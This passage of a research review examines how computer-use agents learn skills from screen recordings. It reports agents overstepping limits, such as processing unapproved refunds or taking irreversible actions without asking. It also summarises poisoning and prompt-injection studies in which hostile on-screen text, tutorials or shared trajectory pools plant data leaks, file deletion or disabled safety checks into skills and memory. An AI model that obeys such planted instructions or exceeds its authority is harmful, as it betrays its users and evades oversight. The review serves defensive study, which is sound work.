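| Category "Travel" | Input, chosen to suit the receipt | A hotel or a meal may need a different category |
| The expenses site and the "New claim" button | Fixed, identified by name rather than position | Every claim starts there |
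| Attaching the receipt before submitting | Fixed | A claim without a receipt would be incomplete |
| The words "Awaiting approval" | Fixed, as the final check | They confirm that the site accepted the claim |
| Cost centre 4410 | Unclear | It could belong to her department or to the project she travelled for |
| Dismissing the chat message | Left out | It has nothing to do with the claim |

The cost centre could be a constant or a placeholder, in Halbert's terms, and the screen doesn't show which. If the model treats 4410 as a constant but it was the code for one project, later claims for other projects will go to the wrong budget. The final check won't catch the error, because the site will still show "Awaiting approval".

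Other rules leave no trace in the recording. Perhaps the company requires a manager's permission before anyone spends more than £100. That rule doesn't apply to a claim for £86.40, so it wouldn't appear in the video or the input log. Neither would a deadline she met without thinking about it, or a ban on first-class tickets when hers was standard class. She may also have compared the receipt with her calendar by eye, which would show up as a pause at most.

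A text skill can include the £100 limit if someone supplies it in the original request, in spoken commentary or by editing the draft. Otherwise the model should leave it out, because under the authoring rules it must not invent requirements. DemoCUA's users can also revise the text before they use it, but an unedited demonstration would lead the agent to follow the steps for small claims. Behaviour cloning could in principle learn the limit from many claims above and below it, but a general training set is unlikely to contain one company's claims.

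Sometimes a rule does appear on the screen. The expenses site might display a note that larger claims need permission, and a good skill should include it. The supplier's PDF, also on the screen, might contain a sentence about how to process the payment, and a screenshot shows both as text. The principle that the written task sets the goal gives the model some reason to leave out the supplier's sentence, but a request as short as "file an expense claim" doesn't help it much in deciding.

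## How well does one demonstration carry over to new tasks?

A user may replay a saved skill to repeat the demonstrated task exactly, but more often the inputs change, such as the date of a booking or the name of a customer. The interface may also have changed since the recording, with a button moved or a page added to a form. Or the user may want the same job done in a different application, such as booking a flight on another airline's website. An agent that handles one of these situations well may still fail in the others, so each needs its own test.

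Besides *Work2Skill*, *UI-Mate* and *ShowUI-Aloha*, two projects have measured how much demonstrations help. *Instruction Agent* (Li, Hultquist and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft agent that turns one recording into step-by-step instructions and follows them strictly. *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents BrowserBC, which turns records of people's web browsing into a library of text skills.

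| Study | Models that did the tasks | Same task | Changed inputs | Changed interface | Another application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Work2Skill* | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Qwen3.5-9B | 350 tasks | 64 tasks | No | No |
| *UI-Mate* | UI-Mate-27B, Kimi K2.6 | 73 tasks | 10-task pilot, no scores published | No | No |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o, with UI-TARS-1.5 to locate controls | 20 tasks | No | No | No |
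| Yang and colleagues | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 410 web tasks, with skills from the same task or task family | Not reported separately | Some live websites, but no separate result | No |
| *ShowUI-Aloha* | GPT-4o | No | 361 tasks | No | No |

All the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the table now have more capable successors, so the absolute success rates are out of date. On OSWorkerBench, a set of 100 long office tasks which *UI-Mate* introduced, the newer GPT-5.6-Sol fully completed 71 tasks with no demonstration, against 62 for Opus 4.8 and 41 for UI-Mate-27B. The difference a demonstration makes to the same model is more informative, though this difference could also shrink as models improve.

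### Repeating the same task

*Work2Skill* has the broadest results. It recorded people completing 64 tasks from MyPCBench, a benchmark of personal office work and everyday errands, and 286 from OSWorld, a widely used benchmark of desktop and web tasks. It discarded recordings that failed or left out key steps. Four models then wrote skills from the remaining recordings, and each attempted the tasks with and without its own skills. The table gives the average score out of 100, including partial credit, with the number of tasks that earned full credit in brackets.

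| Model | 64 MyPCBench tasks | 64 changed versions of them | 286 OSWorld tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.7 → 85.3 (15 → 31) | 73.5 → 81.8 (24 → 30) | 74.5 → 82.0 (203 → 225) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.5 → 86.2 (27 → 32) | 83.3 → 87.2 (29 → 35) | 79.2 → 82.3 (223 → 227) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.4 → 44.6 (6 → 13) | 42.9 → 51.6 (8 → 14) | 32.5 → 36.4 (92 → 103) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.3 → 34.1 (4 → 8) | 27.8 → 36.3 (4 → 8) | 27.5 → 33.4 (77 → 93) |

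Every model did better with skills on every set of tasks, but not always by much. GPT-5.5 doubled the number of MyPCBench tasks it fully completed, while Opus 4.8 gained only four tasks out of 286 on OSWorld, where it already did well.

Demonstrations don't always help. The four models also received guidance that two other systems, ShowUI-Aloha and Demo2Tutorial, had produced from the same recordings. In 12 of the 24 comparisons, the model scored lower than without guidance. ShowUI-Aloha's guidance lowered all four models' scores on OSWorld by 0.3 to 2.7 points, and on MyPCBench it reduced Opus 4.8's full completions from 27 to 22.

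Some of these drops are too small to mean much, and the test probably understates how well both systems work. The researchers kept only ShowUI-Aloha's list of actions, without its notes on what was on the screen and what should happen next, and they removed the images from Demo2Tutorial's tutorials. Still, the bare list of actions lowered the score in eight of 12 comparisons, so a plain record of someone's steps may well do more harm than good.

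How well a skill works also depends on what the recording contains. In one test, GPT-5.5 wrote skills from incomplete recordings and then used them on the MyPCBench tasks. Without the still images linked to each action, its score fell by 10.6 points, to just below its score with no skill, even though it could still consult the video. Removing the names and roles of the controls lowered the score by at least five points. Removing the input log and the marks on the images did too, and caused the largest drop in full completions. Skills based on written descriptions of the actions, without images, worked better than skills based on raw video alone.

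How much a skill helps also depends on which model wrote it. GPT-5.5 gained 10.5 points from its own skills but only 1.1 from those written by the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, which itself did slightly better with GPT-5.5's skills than with its own. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern on 30 web tasks. Skills written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the success rates of two different agents by 24 and 20 points, while those written by Qwen-3.7-plus made little difference.

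*UI-Mate* tested longer work using 33 OSWorkerBench tasks that each need three to five applications, and paired each one with a demonstration of the same task. The demonstrations came from a stronger agent rather than a person, and human annotators cleaned them up. With a demonstration, UI-Mate-27B met every requirement in 35.4% of attempts, up from 17.2% without one, and its average progress rose from 67.9% to 81.1%. It also took more steps, 216 on average instead of 173, because without a demonstration it often stopped when only part of the work was done.

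The team also picked 30 OSWorld tasks that UI-Mate-27B had failed and a stronger agent could solve. Demonstrations raised UI-Mate-27B's average score from 40.3% to 65.8%. Its score rose on 18 tasks, stayed the same on eight, and fell on four. The agent may have misapplied the demonstrated steps in those four, or the steps may not have fit what was on the screen.

In one of the team's game-development tasks, the agent had to set which bullet a character fires. Without a demonstration, it found the right file but attached it to one copy of the character in one level, and concluded that it had finished. The demonstration showed that the change belonged in the character's reusable template. The two operations look almost the same on screen, and the written request didn't explain the difference.

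Li and colleagues took the 130 OSWorld tasks that three leading open-source agents had all failed, sampled 20 at random, and recorded a person doing each one. Their agent then completed 12 of the 20. This is a good result for GPT-4o, but the team didn't run its agent without the recordings, so it isn't clear how much of the success came from the demonstrations rather than the rest of the system.

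BrowserBC produced the largest gains. Sonnet 4.6 went from 156 to 210 completed tasks out of 258 on WebArena-Hard, which uses websites the researchers host themselves, and from 50 to 104 out of 152 on ClawBench, which uses live commercial websites. But each ClawBench task came with a skill matched to that task or its subject area, and the model that wrote the skills could draw on the benchmark's marking criteria. An ordinary user's recording doesn't include such criteria, so the ClawBench gain probably overstates what a recording alone can do.

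### Changing the inputs

To test new inputs, *Work2Skill* adds one altered version of each MyPCBench task and reuses the original skill unchanged. One task is to book a Friday evening flight to New York with a seat on the left, which the altered version changes to a Tuesday morning flight to Philadelphia with a seat on the right. Another altered task requires the two smallest holdings in an account instead of the three largest, so an agent that copied the demonstrated choice would get it wrong.

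The skills still helped all four models on the altered tasks. Three of them gained about as many tasks as they had on the original set. GPT-5.5 gained six instead of 16, which may mean that some of its earlier improvement depended on details of the original tasks. It had also done better on the altered tasks to begin with, so it had less room to improve.

The prompt in these tests included a warning that the skill was only advisory, that the user's instruction took priority, and that the agent shouldn't assume any names or values from the recording. Without this warning, an agent might copy more details from the recording.

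In *ShowUI-Aloha*, a tester demonstrated a task related to each OSWorld task, and the agent then attempted the original. In one case, the tester copied a single picture from one folder to another, and the agent had to copy every file whose name matched a pattern while preserving the folder structure, which is a bigger change than a new date or destination. The agent completed 217 of 361 tasks (60.1%).

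The most important comparison covers only 30 of these tasks, of which the agent completed 19 with demonstrations and 11 without. Success also varied by type of task, from 91.3% in the Chrome browser to 37.6% on tasks that used several applications.

OSWorkerBench also has a second set of demonstrations, which pairs 45 tasks with recordings of people doing something similar but not identical. *UI-Mate* reports no overall result for this set. In a pilot on ten of the tasks, the demonstrations gave a net benefit only after the researchers repeated the demonstrated segment to match the number of items in the new task. Even then, the results weren't stable enough to report as a main finding. *UI-Mate* warns that its success with same-task demonstrations shouldn't count as evidence that a procedure transfers to a different task.

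That pilot points to a common difficulty. If someone demonstrates how to update one customer record and the next task involves seven, the agent has to work out that it should repeat part of the procedure. A person would see this immediately, but an agent following a checklist might update one record, mark the step complete and move on.

### New interfaces and other applications

None of the five projects measured what happens when only the interface changes. A direct test would keep the task and the skill the same, then move a button, rename a menu or add a page, and compare success before and after.

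The closest evidence comes from BrowserBC's tests on live websites, whose layouts can change between runs. A skill that relied on fixed positions would probably have failed there, so the improvement suggests some tolerance for change. But Yang and colleagues didn't record which pages had changed or compare results on changed and unchanged pages. They say they evaluate robustness to altered pages and generalisation across sites, though they report no separate figures for either.

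There is even less evidence on whether a skill learned in one application works in another. Many OSWorkerBench tasks involve several applications, but the demonstrations used the same applications. Yang and colleagues tried BrowserBC on 30 desktop tasks, but they wrote new skills from desktop demonstrations. The agent completed 11 tasks without skills and 17 with them, so the method for making skills worked outside the browser, but the experiment didn't test skills learned on websites in desktop programs.

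The published results give little idea of how well a saved skill would work after a website changes its design. This matters to anyone who relies on a skill for long, because a site such as a company's expenses system will probably be redesigned eventually.

### How small errors add up

Even when a skill fits the task, the agent has to get many steps right in a row. If a task has n steps and step number i succeeds with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, the probability that every step succeeds is

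P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Li and colleagues use this formula to explain why precision matters at each step. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, an agent will complete all 35 steps of a task about 70% of the time. That length is realistic, since the OSWorld recordings in *Work2Skill* average about 35 actions. To reach 90%, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time. UI-Mate-27B averages 216 steps on the long office tasks when given a demonstration. At that length, a 99% success rate per step would give a perfect run only about 11% of the time.

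But real errors aren't independent. An agent that opens the wrong customer's record may do every remaining step correctly, but on the wrong record. Researchers who study imitation learning, in which a model learns to act by copying an expert, have calculated how severe this problem can get.

Suppose a task has H steps, each worth at most one point. A behaviour-cloned model chooses a different action from the expert with probability at most ε at each step, as long as it is in the kind of situation the expert would have encountered. After its first mistake, it may end up somewhere no demonstration covered. In the worst case it then loses every remaining point, which is H points if the mistake comes at the first step, H − 1 at the second, and so on. Adding these up gives

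expected loss ≤ ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2

The limit on the expected loss grows roughly with the square of the task's length, so a task twice as long has a limit about four times as high. With an error rate of 1% and 35 steps, the model could lose up to 6.3 of its 35 points on average. The chance of making any mistake grows more slowly, in proportion to the task's length. The expected loss grows faster because a longer task has both more chances for a mistake and more points left to lose after one.

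This is a worst case, but some tasks do reach it. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) includes an example in which the loss matches the quadratic bound up to a constant factor, so no better guarantee can hold for behaviour cloning in general. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) expresses a similar bound in terms of the number of demonstrations. If there are |S| possible situations and the expert always acts the same way in each, the loss after N demonstrations is at most on the order of

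|S|H²/N

With one demonstration (N = 1), the bound exceeds the total number of points available, so it guarantees nothing. The number of possible screens is also enormous.

Errors can be an even bigger problem when actions vary continuously, as a robot's movements do. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that they can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and that longer demonstrations don't remove the problem. Most computer use tolerates small errors better, because a click that lands a few pixels off usually still hits the button.

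These bounds apply to models trained to copy an expert. An agent that reads a skill can also use general knowledge, such as what an error message means and how to close a pop-up. It may therefore do much better than the worst case, provided it checks the result of each action and responds to it.

### Correcting errors along the way

One way to correct a copied procedure is to bring the expert back. In a method called DAgger, the model acts for itself, the expert shows what to do in the situations it actually reaches, and the model then trains on those examples as well. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) reviews a result in which this reduces the bound to the order of

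μ|S|H/N

The loss now grows in proportion to the length of the task, not its square. The new term, μ, limits how much loss one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Correction helps a lot when mistakes are easy to undo, because μ is small, but the advantage disappears when a single mistake can ruin everything that follows, because μ can then be as large as H. The 2020 work on fundamental limits likewise proves that access to the expert doesn't improve the worst case.

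Researchers still disagree about how much of DAgger's practical success comes from preventing errors from building up. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) points out that experiments favouring DAgger usually don't isolate the effect of the training loss, and that the benefits might have other causes.

The value of μ for a computer-use agent depends heavily on the step. A wrong figure in a draft form is easy to fix before the agent presses "Submit", but a payment to the wrong account or an email to the wrong customer may be impossible to undo.

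Most agents have no expert available to correct them, so they have to correct themselves. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, compare this to feedback in control engineering, where a system that feeds the result of each action into its next decision can correct deviations that might otherwise accumulate. They also warn that language models sometimes repeat an earlier plan without accounting for what just happened, so giving the agent a new screenshot isn't always enough.

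Li and colleagues tested self-correction directly. After each step, one component of their agent compares screenshots from before and after to check that the action worked. If it didn't, a second component tries to return to the earlier state and repeat the step. The full agent completed 12 of the 20 tasks, compared with nine without the second component and eight without either. This result fits the theory, though the sample is small.

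In a related finding, Yang and colleagues' agent completed 81.4% of the WebArena-Hard tasks when it could depart from its skill, but only 77.5% when it had to follow the skill whatever was on the screen. BrowserBC's skills also cut the average number of actions from 31.2 to 22.7, which gives the agent fewer opportunities for error.

Self-correction works only on errors the agent can detect. The agent can see from a screenshot that a click failed to open a menu, but not that it entered a valid but wrong cost centre on an expense claim.

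### Limits that a recording doesn't show

An agent that carried out every step perfectly would still make some mistakes, because a recording leaves out rules that didn't affect what the user did. Suppose a company allows refunds of up to £50 unless the account is under investigation, and a support worker records herself refunding a customer £30. She would make the same clicks if neither rule existed, so the recording doesn't show the agent either one.

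A second recording of a £45 refund would help only a little, because it would show only that the limit, if there is one, is at least £45. To learn where the limit is, the model needs an example in which the worker stops, perhaps at £60, and asks her manager. People rarely record such examples, because the obvious way to demonstrate a task is to complete it. Exceptions are even harder to learn, since each may depend on something different, such as the customer's country, the age of the order or a note on the account.

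A model that writes a skill from the £30 refund might therefore describe it as a procedure for refunds in general. If the next request were for £500, an agent following the skill would find the order, enter the amount, press the button and check for the confirmation message. The company would then have made a payment that nobody approved, even though no attacker had tampered with the recording, the skill or the website.

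Background knowledge can supply some of what a demonstration leaves out. The restaurant-booking skill in *Work2Skill* includes an instruction not to accept a different time unless the task allows it, although the user's request didn't mention that possibility. A capable model may also infer that large refunds usually need approval. But it can't infer that this company's limit is £50, and applying a sensible limit of £200 would still break the rule.

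The benchmarks above reveal little about this problem because they mostly reward finishing tasks. *Work2Skill* excluded OSWorld tasks that a person couldn't validly complete, and *UI-Mate* left infeasible tasks out of its OSWorld subset. For a case study based on a visa application, *UI-Mate* also removed a requirement that the agent ask the user a question. These choices are reasonable for measuring whether demonstrations help agents finish their work, but they leave out many situations in which the agent should stop. A skill that makes an agent more persistent could therefore score well while making it more likely to exceed its authority.

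*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) studies harm of this kind, which it defines as unsafe behaviour that departs from what the user wanted and arises from ordinary instructions in an ordinary setting, without manipulation. The definition excludes simple mistakes. Where the agent's reasoning is available, that reasoning must show a coordinated effort towards the harmful result. A misread digit wouldn't count, but a £500 refund is less clear, because the agent would be making the payment deliberately without knowing it was forbidden.

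*The Memory Trap* (2026) comes closest to directly testing whether agents apply procedures too broadly. An agent first completes a harmless task, such as a file clean-up, that encourages a particular way of working. In a new session, it receives either the transcript or its own note about the task, along with a different job where that way of working isn't appropriate, such as a payment change. The researchers measure whether the agent takes an irreversible action without asking the user or running a check that would have revealed a problem. They find that memories of harmless work can make agents act too freely on other tasks. These memories come from the agent's own interactions rather than from a recording of a person, but a saved skill could plausibly have the same effect.

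*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested five models on three benchmarks and found that skills which improved performance on harmless tasks also led agents to break safety requirements more often when a request was harmful. This happened even when experts had selected the guidance, and the effect grew as the skills developed through feedback from harmless tasks. Because the requests were harmful, the results don't show how often an honest user's skill would lead an agent to overstep a limit. They do show that improving an agent's ability to perform an action can weaken its ability to judge whether the action is allowed.

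An agent sometimes needs information that is available but not on the screen where it acts. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents on everyday hazards such as allergies and medication interactions. No instruction states the rule, so the agent can recognize the hazard only by combining two facts that are harmless on their own. Similarly, the refund worker's decision might depend on an account note that she read before opening the payment page.

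She would probably hesitate before refunding £500. An agent using her skill has no similar reason to pause unless someone has written a limit into the skill or the payment system enforces one. It could process a queue of refunds before anyone checked the total.

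## Can someone else corrupt what the agent learns from?

A skill that overpays refunds because nobody recorded the limit is an honest mistake. An outsider can cause similar harm on purpose by putting false or hostile material where the agent will learn from it. That material could be on the screen while a user records a task, in a demonstration or tutorial video that a stranger made, or in a pool of trajectories to which many people contribute. (An attacker who can edit the finished skill file doesn't need any of these.)

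Most of the evidence on these vulnerabilities comes from agents' own trajectories and memories, and hardly any comes from recordings of people at work.

| Where hostile material gets in | Who could put it there | Public tests |
|---|---|---|
| The screen during a recording | Anyone whose email, document, message or web page appears on it | None found for skills made from human recordings; tests of agent memory come closest |
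| Demonstrations and tutorial videos by strangers | Whoever makes or uploads them | None found with deliberately hostile tutorials |
| Shared pools of trajectories | Any contributor, or whoever controls a source of logs | Several, all using agents' trajectories |

### Hostile text on screen during a recording

Suppose the supplier's PDF in the expenses recording includes an instruction to any AI that reads it about where to send future receipts. The employee may scroll past it without noticing. With either OpenAI's or Anthropic's recorder, the instruction could reach the model that drafts the skill.

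Developers know about this problem. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a service that turns agents' trajectories into skills. It lists among the service's risks that the model may keep instructions from tool or user text in a skill. The service can also accept a skill without a person reviewing it. OpenAI's warning about Chronicle points to the same risk.

No public test appears to measure how often hostile text in a human screen recording ends up in a skill the agent learns. *Work2Skill* documents its recordings in more detail than most papers do, but people made them in the benchmarks' own environments, where outsiders had little chance to put anything on the screen.

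The closest evidence comes from tests of agents' memories. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) gave two agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw, documents containing hostile instructions, then checked whether the agents saved the instructions. The document's format strongly affected whether they did.

| Format of the document | Claude Code saved the instruction | OpenClaw saved the instruction |
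|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 91.4% | 99.4% |
| PDF | 61.9% | 67.2% |
| Image | 47.5% | 54.5% |

Both programs ran on DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the results don't show how Anthropic's models would have behaved. They suggest that hostile text may succeed less often in a screenshot than as plain text. The researchers say this may be because images and PDFs need an extra processing step, after which the agent is more likely to treat their contents as untrusted. The agent may not treat a recording the user has just made with the same caution. A recorder that collects window content or the accessibility tree could also pass the hostile text to the agent as plain text.

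Recordings of human actions should make this attack harder. If the employee ignores the line in the PDF, she leaves no matching click or keystroke, so a model that builds its steps from her actions has good reason to leave the line out. But the model can't discard everything she didn't act on, because a useful skill may also need rules that appear only as text on the screen.

A model that learns a task from one recording has no other recordings to compare it with. If ten employees had recorded the same task with different suppliers, a strange instruction in one PDF would at least look like an exception.

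### Tutorials and demonstrations from strangers

Some agents find their own videos to learn from. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents*, built an agent that searches YouTube when it receives a task. It collects up to 50 results per search and keeps English videos shorter than ten minutes. A model then chooses ten based on their titles and descriptions, and another model checks each video's transcript and ten of its frames to confirm that the video shows the relevant software.

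A vision-language model works out what the presenter did and divides the video into short segments, each with a stated goal. Before each action, the agent picks the segment that best fits the current screen, or none. The videos raised the success rate by 2.1 percentage points on OSWorld and 4.2 on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, compared with strong agents that had no videos.

These filters check whether a video is relevant and whether its steps make sense together, but not who uploaded it. The uploader supplies much of what the filters examine, including the title, description and spoken words. A tutorial that demonstrates the right task in a harmful way could therefore look like a good match.

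Even a well-meaning uploader can corrupt what the agent learns. A presenter might turn off a security setting to get an installation to work, and the agent could copy that step along with the rest. A filter that looks for hidden instructions would miss this, because the harmful part is an ordinary demonstrated action.

Several things should limit the damage. A hostile video has to appear in the search results, pass the filters and be chosen over other videos when the agent selects a segment. Liu and colleagues' agent also uses segments only as temporary guidance, so a bad one doesn't automatically become a saved skill. But the video stays online, and it could mislead the agent on another user's similar task.

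When a model is trained on videos instead, any one video is a tiny part of a training set as large as the one Song and colleagues made from tutorials. But a user can't delete what the model has learned from a bad video.

Liu and colleagues tested whether tutorials help agents and what affects how well agents learn from them. There seems to be no published figure for how often a deliberately hostile tutorial would get through.

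The same gap exists for demonstrations that people share directly. *UI-Mate* trains its agent to ignore unrelated demonstrations, which helps when a user attaches the wrong file. But a malicious demonstration would probably match the screen very well, and the agent is trained to follow demonstrations that match.

### Poisoning a shared pool

*When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen et al., August 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The attacker in the study contributes records to a shared pool and can read the skill they want to change, but can't edit that skill, see other people's records or alter the learning software.

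If the pool contains n trajectories and the attacker supplied k of them, the hostile share is

ρ = k/n

For the attack to work, three conditions must all hold:

success = inclusion ∧ attribution ∧ realisation

The symbol ∧ means "and". Inclusion means the hostile records pass the filter and reach the model. Attribution means the model treats the behaviour in them as a useful general practice, rather than an accident, a one-off or bad advice. Realisation means the behaviour remains in the finished skill after summarising and merging.

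The probability of success is therefore the probability of inclusion, times the probability of attribution given inclusion, times the probability of realisation given both. If 80% of the attempts that reached each stage got through it, about 51% of all attempts would succeed. A defender can stop the attack at any of the three stages.

Chen and colleagues tested this on the multi-user system SkillClaw by trying to corrupt a spreadsheet skill. Each trial used 30 records, three of them hostile, and one round of learning. The team tested six models as the skill writer and four harmful behaviours: leaking data, deleting source files, installing software from the attacker's source and switching off safety checks. They ran 25 trials of each combination, and the target behaviour appeared in the skill in 546 of 600 trials (91.0%).

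The success rate varied by model. GPT-5.4 wrote the behaviour into the skill in 70 of 100 trials, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and one of the Qwen models did so in all 100. The attack also worked when the system had no spreadsheet skill and had to write one, succeeding in 490 of 600 trials across four models.

The team then tried Trace2Skill, which learns from stored records of agents' work. It analyses each record separately, handles successes and failures differently, and combines the lessons in several stages. With Trace2Skill, the behaviour appeared in 369 of 600 trials (61.5%), so the extra stages may have helped, but not enough to make the system safe.

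Switching off safety checks was the easiest behaviour to plant in SkillClaw, at 97.3%, and the hardest in Trace2Skill, at 18.7%. The researchers attribute this difference to how well each behaviour fits the way a system analyses its records. A defence tuned on one system could easily miss the main danger in another.

### Why repetition helps the attacker

In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the number of hostile records and the size of the pool.

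| Hostile records | Records in the pool | Hostile share | Trials in which the behaviour reached the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3.3% | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 6.7% | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 10% | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 3% | 22 of 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 0 of 5 |

The number of hostile records seems to matter more than their share. The attack succeeded in 20% of trials with one hostile record in 30 and in 88% with three in 100, although the proportions are almost the same. This makes sense because these systems are meant to ignore accidents and learn from repeated actions, and a few consistent hostile records look like repeated actions. Adding honest records therefore dilutes the attack less than one might expect.

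This finding doesn't directly apply to a product that learns from a single recording. Corrupting one record had a weak effect in a system that had 29 others to learn from. A model that drafts a skill from one demonstration can't check whether a step recurs in others, so it has to accept or reject each step on other grounds.

### What the trials didn't test

Chen and colleagues used harmless test markers in place of real targets, and no agent carried out the planted behaviour, so the 91% figure does not measure how often agents would do so. An agent that later loaded the skill might refuse the step or never receive a task that called for it.

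The researchers also left SkillClaw's optional quality checks switched off, including one that tests a candidate skill before publication. These checks might have stopped some attempts. All the main trials involved spreadsheets, so the rates could differ in other kinds of work.

Some of the limits could make the danger look smaller than it is. Each trial stopped after one round of learning, but a deployed system keeps learning. Once agents follow a poisoned skill, their trajectories will contain the planted behaviour, which could look like independent confirmation from honest users in the next round. Chen and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't measure it.

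A poisoned skill may also work well enough that nobody investigates. On 100 normal spreadsheet tasks, an agent with a poisoned skill fully solved 20%, compared with 18% for an agent with no skill. The difference is too small to show that the poisoned skill helped, but the skill didn't ruin the agent's ordinary work.

### Attacks that mostly failed

In a later paper, *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (October 2026) had much less success with the same kind of attack. They ran a preliminary test of two earlier methods, one by Chen and colleagues and one from *SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They tried each method nine times on Trace2Skill and nine times on AutoSkill, which learns skills from a user's conversations. Of the 36 attempts, the systems rejected 24 as unsafe and kept only part of the behaviour in nine. The other three succeeded completely, all using the *SkillJack*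 method on Trace2Skill.

The method from Chen and colleagues never fully succeeded, and Trace2Skill rejected all nine attempts. In the original experiments, the method worked on Trace2Skill 61.5% of the time. At that rate, nine failures in a row would happen only about once in 5,000 times. The type of behaviour could explain part of the difference, because at the 18.7% rate for switching off safety checks, nine failures in a row would happen about 15% of the time. More likely, the two teams' set-ups differed in some important way.

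The preliminary test is also hard to reconcile with *SkillPoison*'s main comparison, where the same two methods produced the attacker's intended errors in 7% to 94% of cases. The results aren't directly comparable, because the main comparison measured wrong answers on later tasks, not whether a complete behaviour had entered the skill. But it still makes the 24 rejections weak evidence that current systems can protect themselves. The team was also introducing a new attack, so it had some interest in showing that the old ones were unreliable.

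Its own attack succeeded in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the task and system. The tests used text and code rather than screens.

Attack success rates vary too much across these results for any one of them to be a good estimate for a particular product. The results do show that an attacker can change a skill through a shared pool, without editing the skill's file, and that the model and the learning software strongly affect how often this happens.

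### What carries over to later sessions

Studies of agent memory also examine how an attack affects the agent's later tasks. They are directly relevant to products such as Computer History, and give a rough idea of what a poisoned skill might do.

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran 310 test cases, based on everyday, office and technical work, on 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. In each case, the agent encountered hostile content in one session and received an ordinary request in a later one. On average, the hostile content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and came up again during the later task in 76.1%. It influenced the agent's decision in 53.7% of cases, and in 50.3% the whole attack succeeded, causing the intended harm.

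Attack success dropped most when the agent had to decide whether to act on what it remembered. Agents readily saved and recalled hostile content, but then ignored it in a fair number of cases. Success rates ranged from 33.9% to 64.5% across combinations.

In one of the benchmark's examples, a memory becomes more dangerous than the original text. A supplier's document gives payment details that expire on 30 June. The agent stores the details but not the expiry date, and on 13 July it sends a payment to an account no longer in use. A model writing a skill could lose a condition in the same way, turning an exception into a permanent rule.

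The benchmark assumes that hostile content reaches the agent, so its rates don't account for how hard it is to get the content there. In some cases the attacker planted the content through what looked like an ordinary conversation with the agent, which takes more access than sending an email. Removing the bad memory without losing good ones was unreliable.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tests how long the effect lasts. It places hostile text in a single result that an agent receives from a tool, then lets the agent continue with normal work. In the basic version of the test, the five memory systems stored the text in 61% to 99% of runs. The agent did what the attacker wanted in 8% to 21% of later tasks, and at least once in 15% to 46% of runs.

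In runs of up to 60 sessions, the attack's effect weakened over time on four of the five systems. The exception was Letta, which always keeps part of its memory in the agent's context. The attack still affected about 15% of Letta's tasks after more than 30 sessions.

A long history of harmless conversations offered some protection, because the hostile text had to compete with much more material. When the memory held about 50 of these conversations, the attack affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and with Letta it affected none. But with one system, Memora, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

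A poisoned skill may not lose its influence in the same way, because the agent loads a skill whenever a task matches it. Fifty harmless skills for other jobs would do little to stop the agent from loading a poisoned expenses skill when the user files a claim.

Yang and colleagues also found that hostile text spreads within memory. The agent acted on the text or repeated it, then saved a record of doing so, which created another copy. In the basic test, when the text reappeared in a later session, it came at least partly from these later copies 18% to 40% of the time. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* warns of a similar feedback loop, but in a shared pool rather than one agent's memory.

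In the tests by Huang and colleagues, OpenClaw saved the hostile instruction in 73.7% of trials and Claude Code in 66.9%. When a later session included a task that matched the instruction, OpenClaw leaked private data in 55.5% of trials and Claude Code in 81.7%. Claude Code's rate was only about 32% in the session where it first read the document. The later rate may be higher because the agent treats its own notes as the user's wishes. But the researchers chose the later tasks to match the stored instruction, which an attacker can't usually arrange. They also ran the tests in a simulated workspace with no real accounts.

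These studies mostly used text. *MemVenom* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned memories can also redirect web agents that read screenshots, provided the attacker can insert entries into the memory.

### Deleting the source

Deleting hostile material may not remove its effect once the agent has learned a skill from it. Ying and colleagues tested this with 25 tasks designed to set off the planted behaviour. The behaviour occurred in 17 tasks when the hostile records were directly in the agent's context, and in 10 when the agent instead chose from the skills it had learned. After the researchers deleted the original records, it still occurred in 8.

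The paper reports this as 80% persistence, which is accurate but based on only ten tasks. Deleting the records left the skills in place in eight of them, as expected, because the system stores skills separately from records. The other two results may be just random variation.

The study has other, more important limits. The researchers tested one model and counted the attack as successful on a task when their detectors flagged the skill the agent had chosen, without running that skill. In a related test, the attack worked on 18 of 32 tasks, but 305 of the 356 skills in the library came from hostile records. An ordinary user's library would presumably contain far fewer such skills.

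Ying and colleagues also found that a judge model flagged 98.5% of the hostile trajectories but only 11.4% of the skills made from them. This gap probably overstates how much the conversion hides hostile content, because the system made 264 skills from 65 trajectories, and some may have contained only the harmless parts. Still, a reviewer who sees only the finished skill could miss something that was obvious in the trajectory.

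Anthropic's recorder also stores its screenshots separately from the skill, so a user who deletes the screenshots may lose the only evidence of where a strange step came from.

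## Can a saved or shared skill carry hostile instructions?

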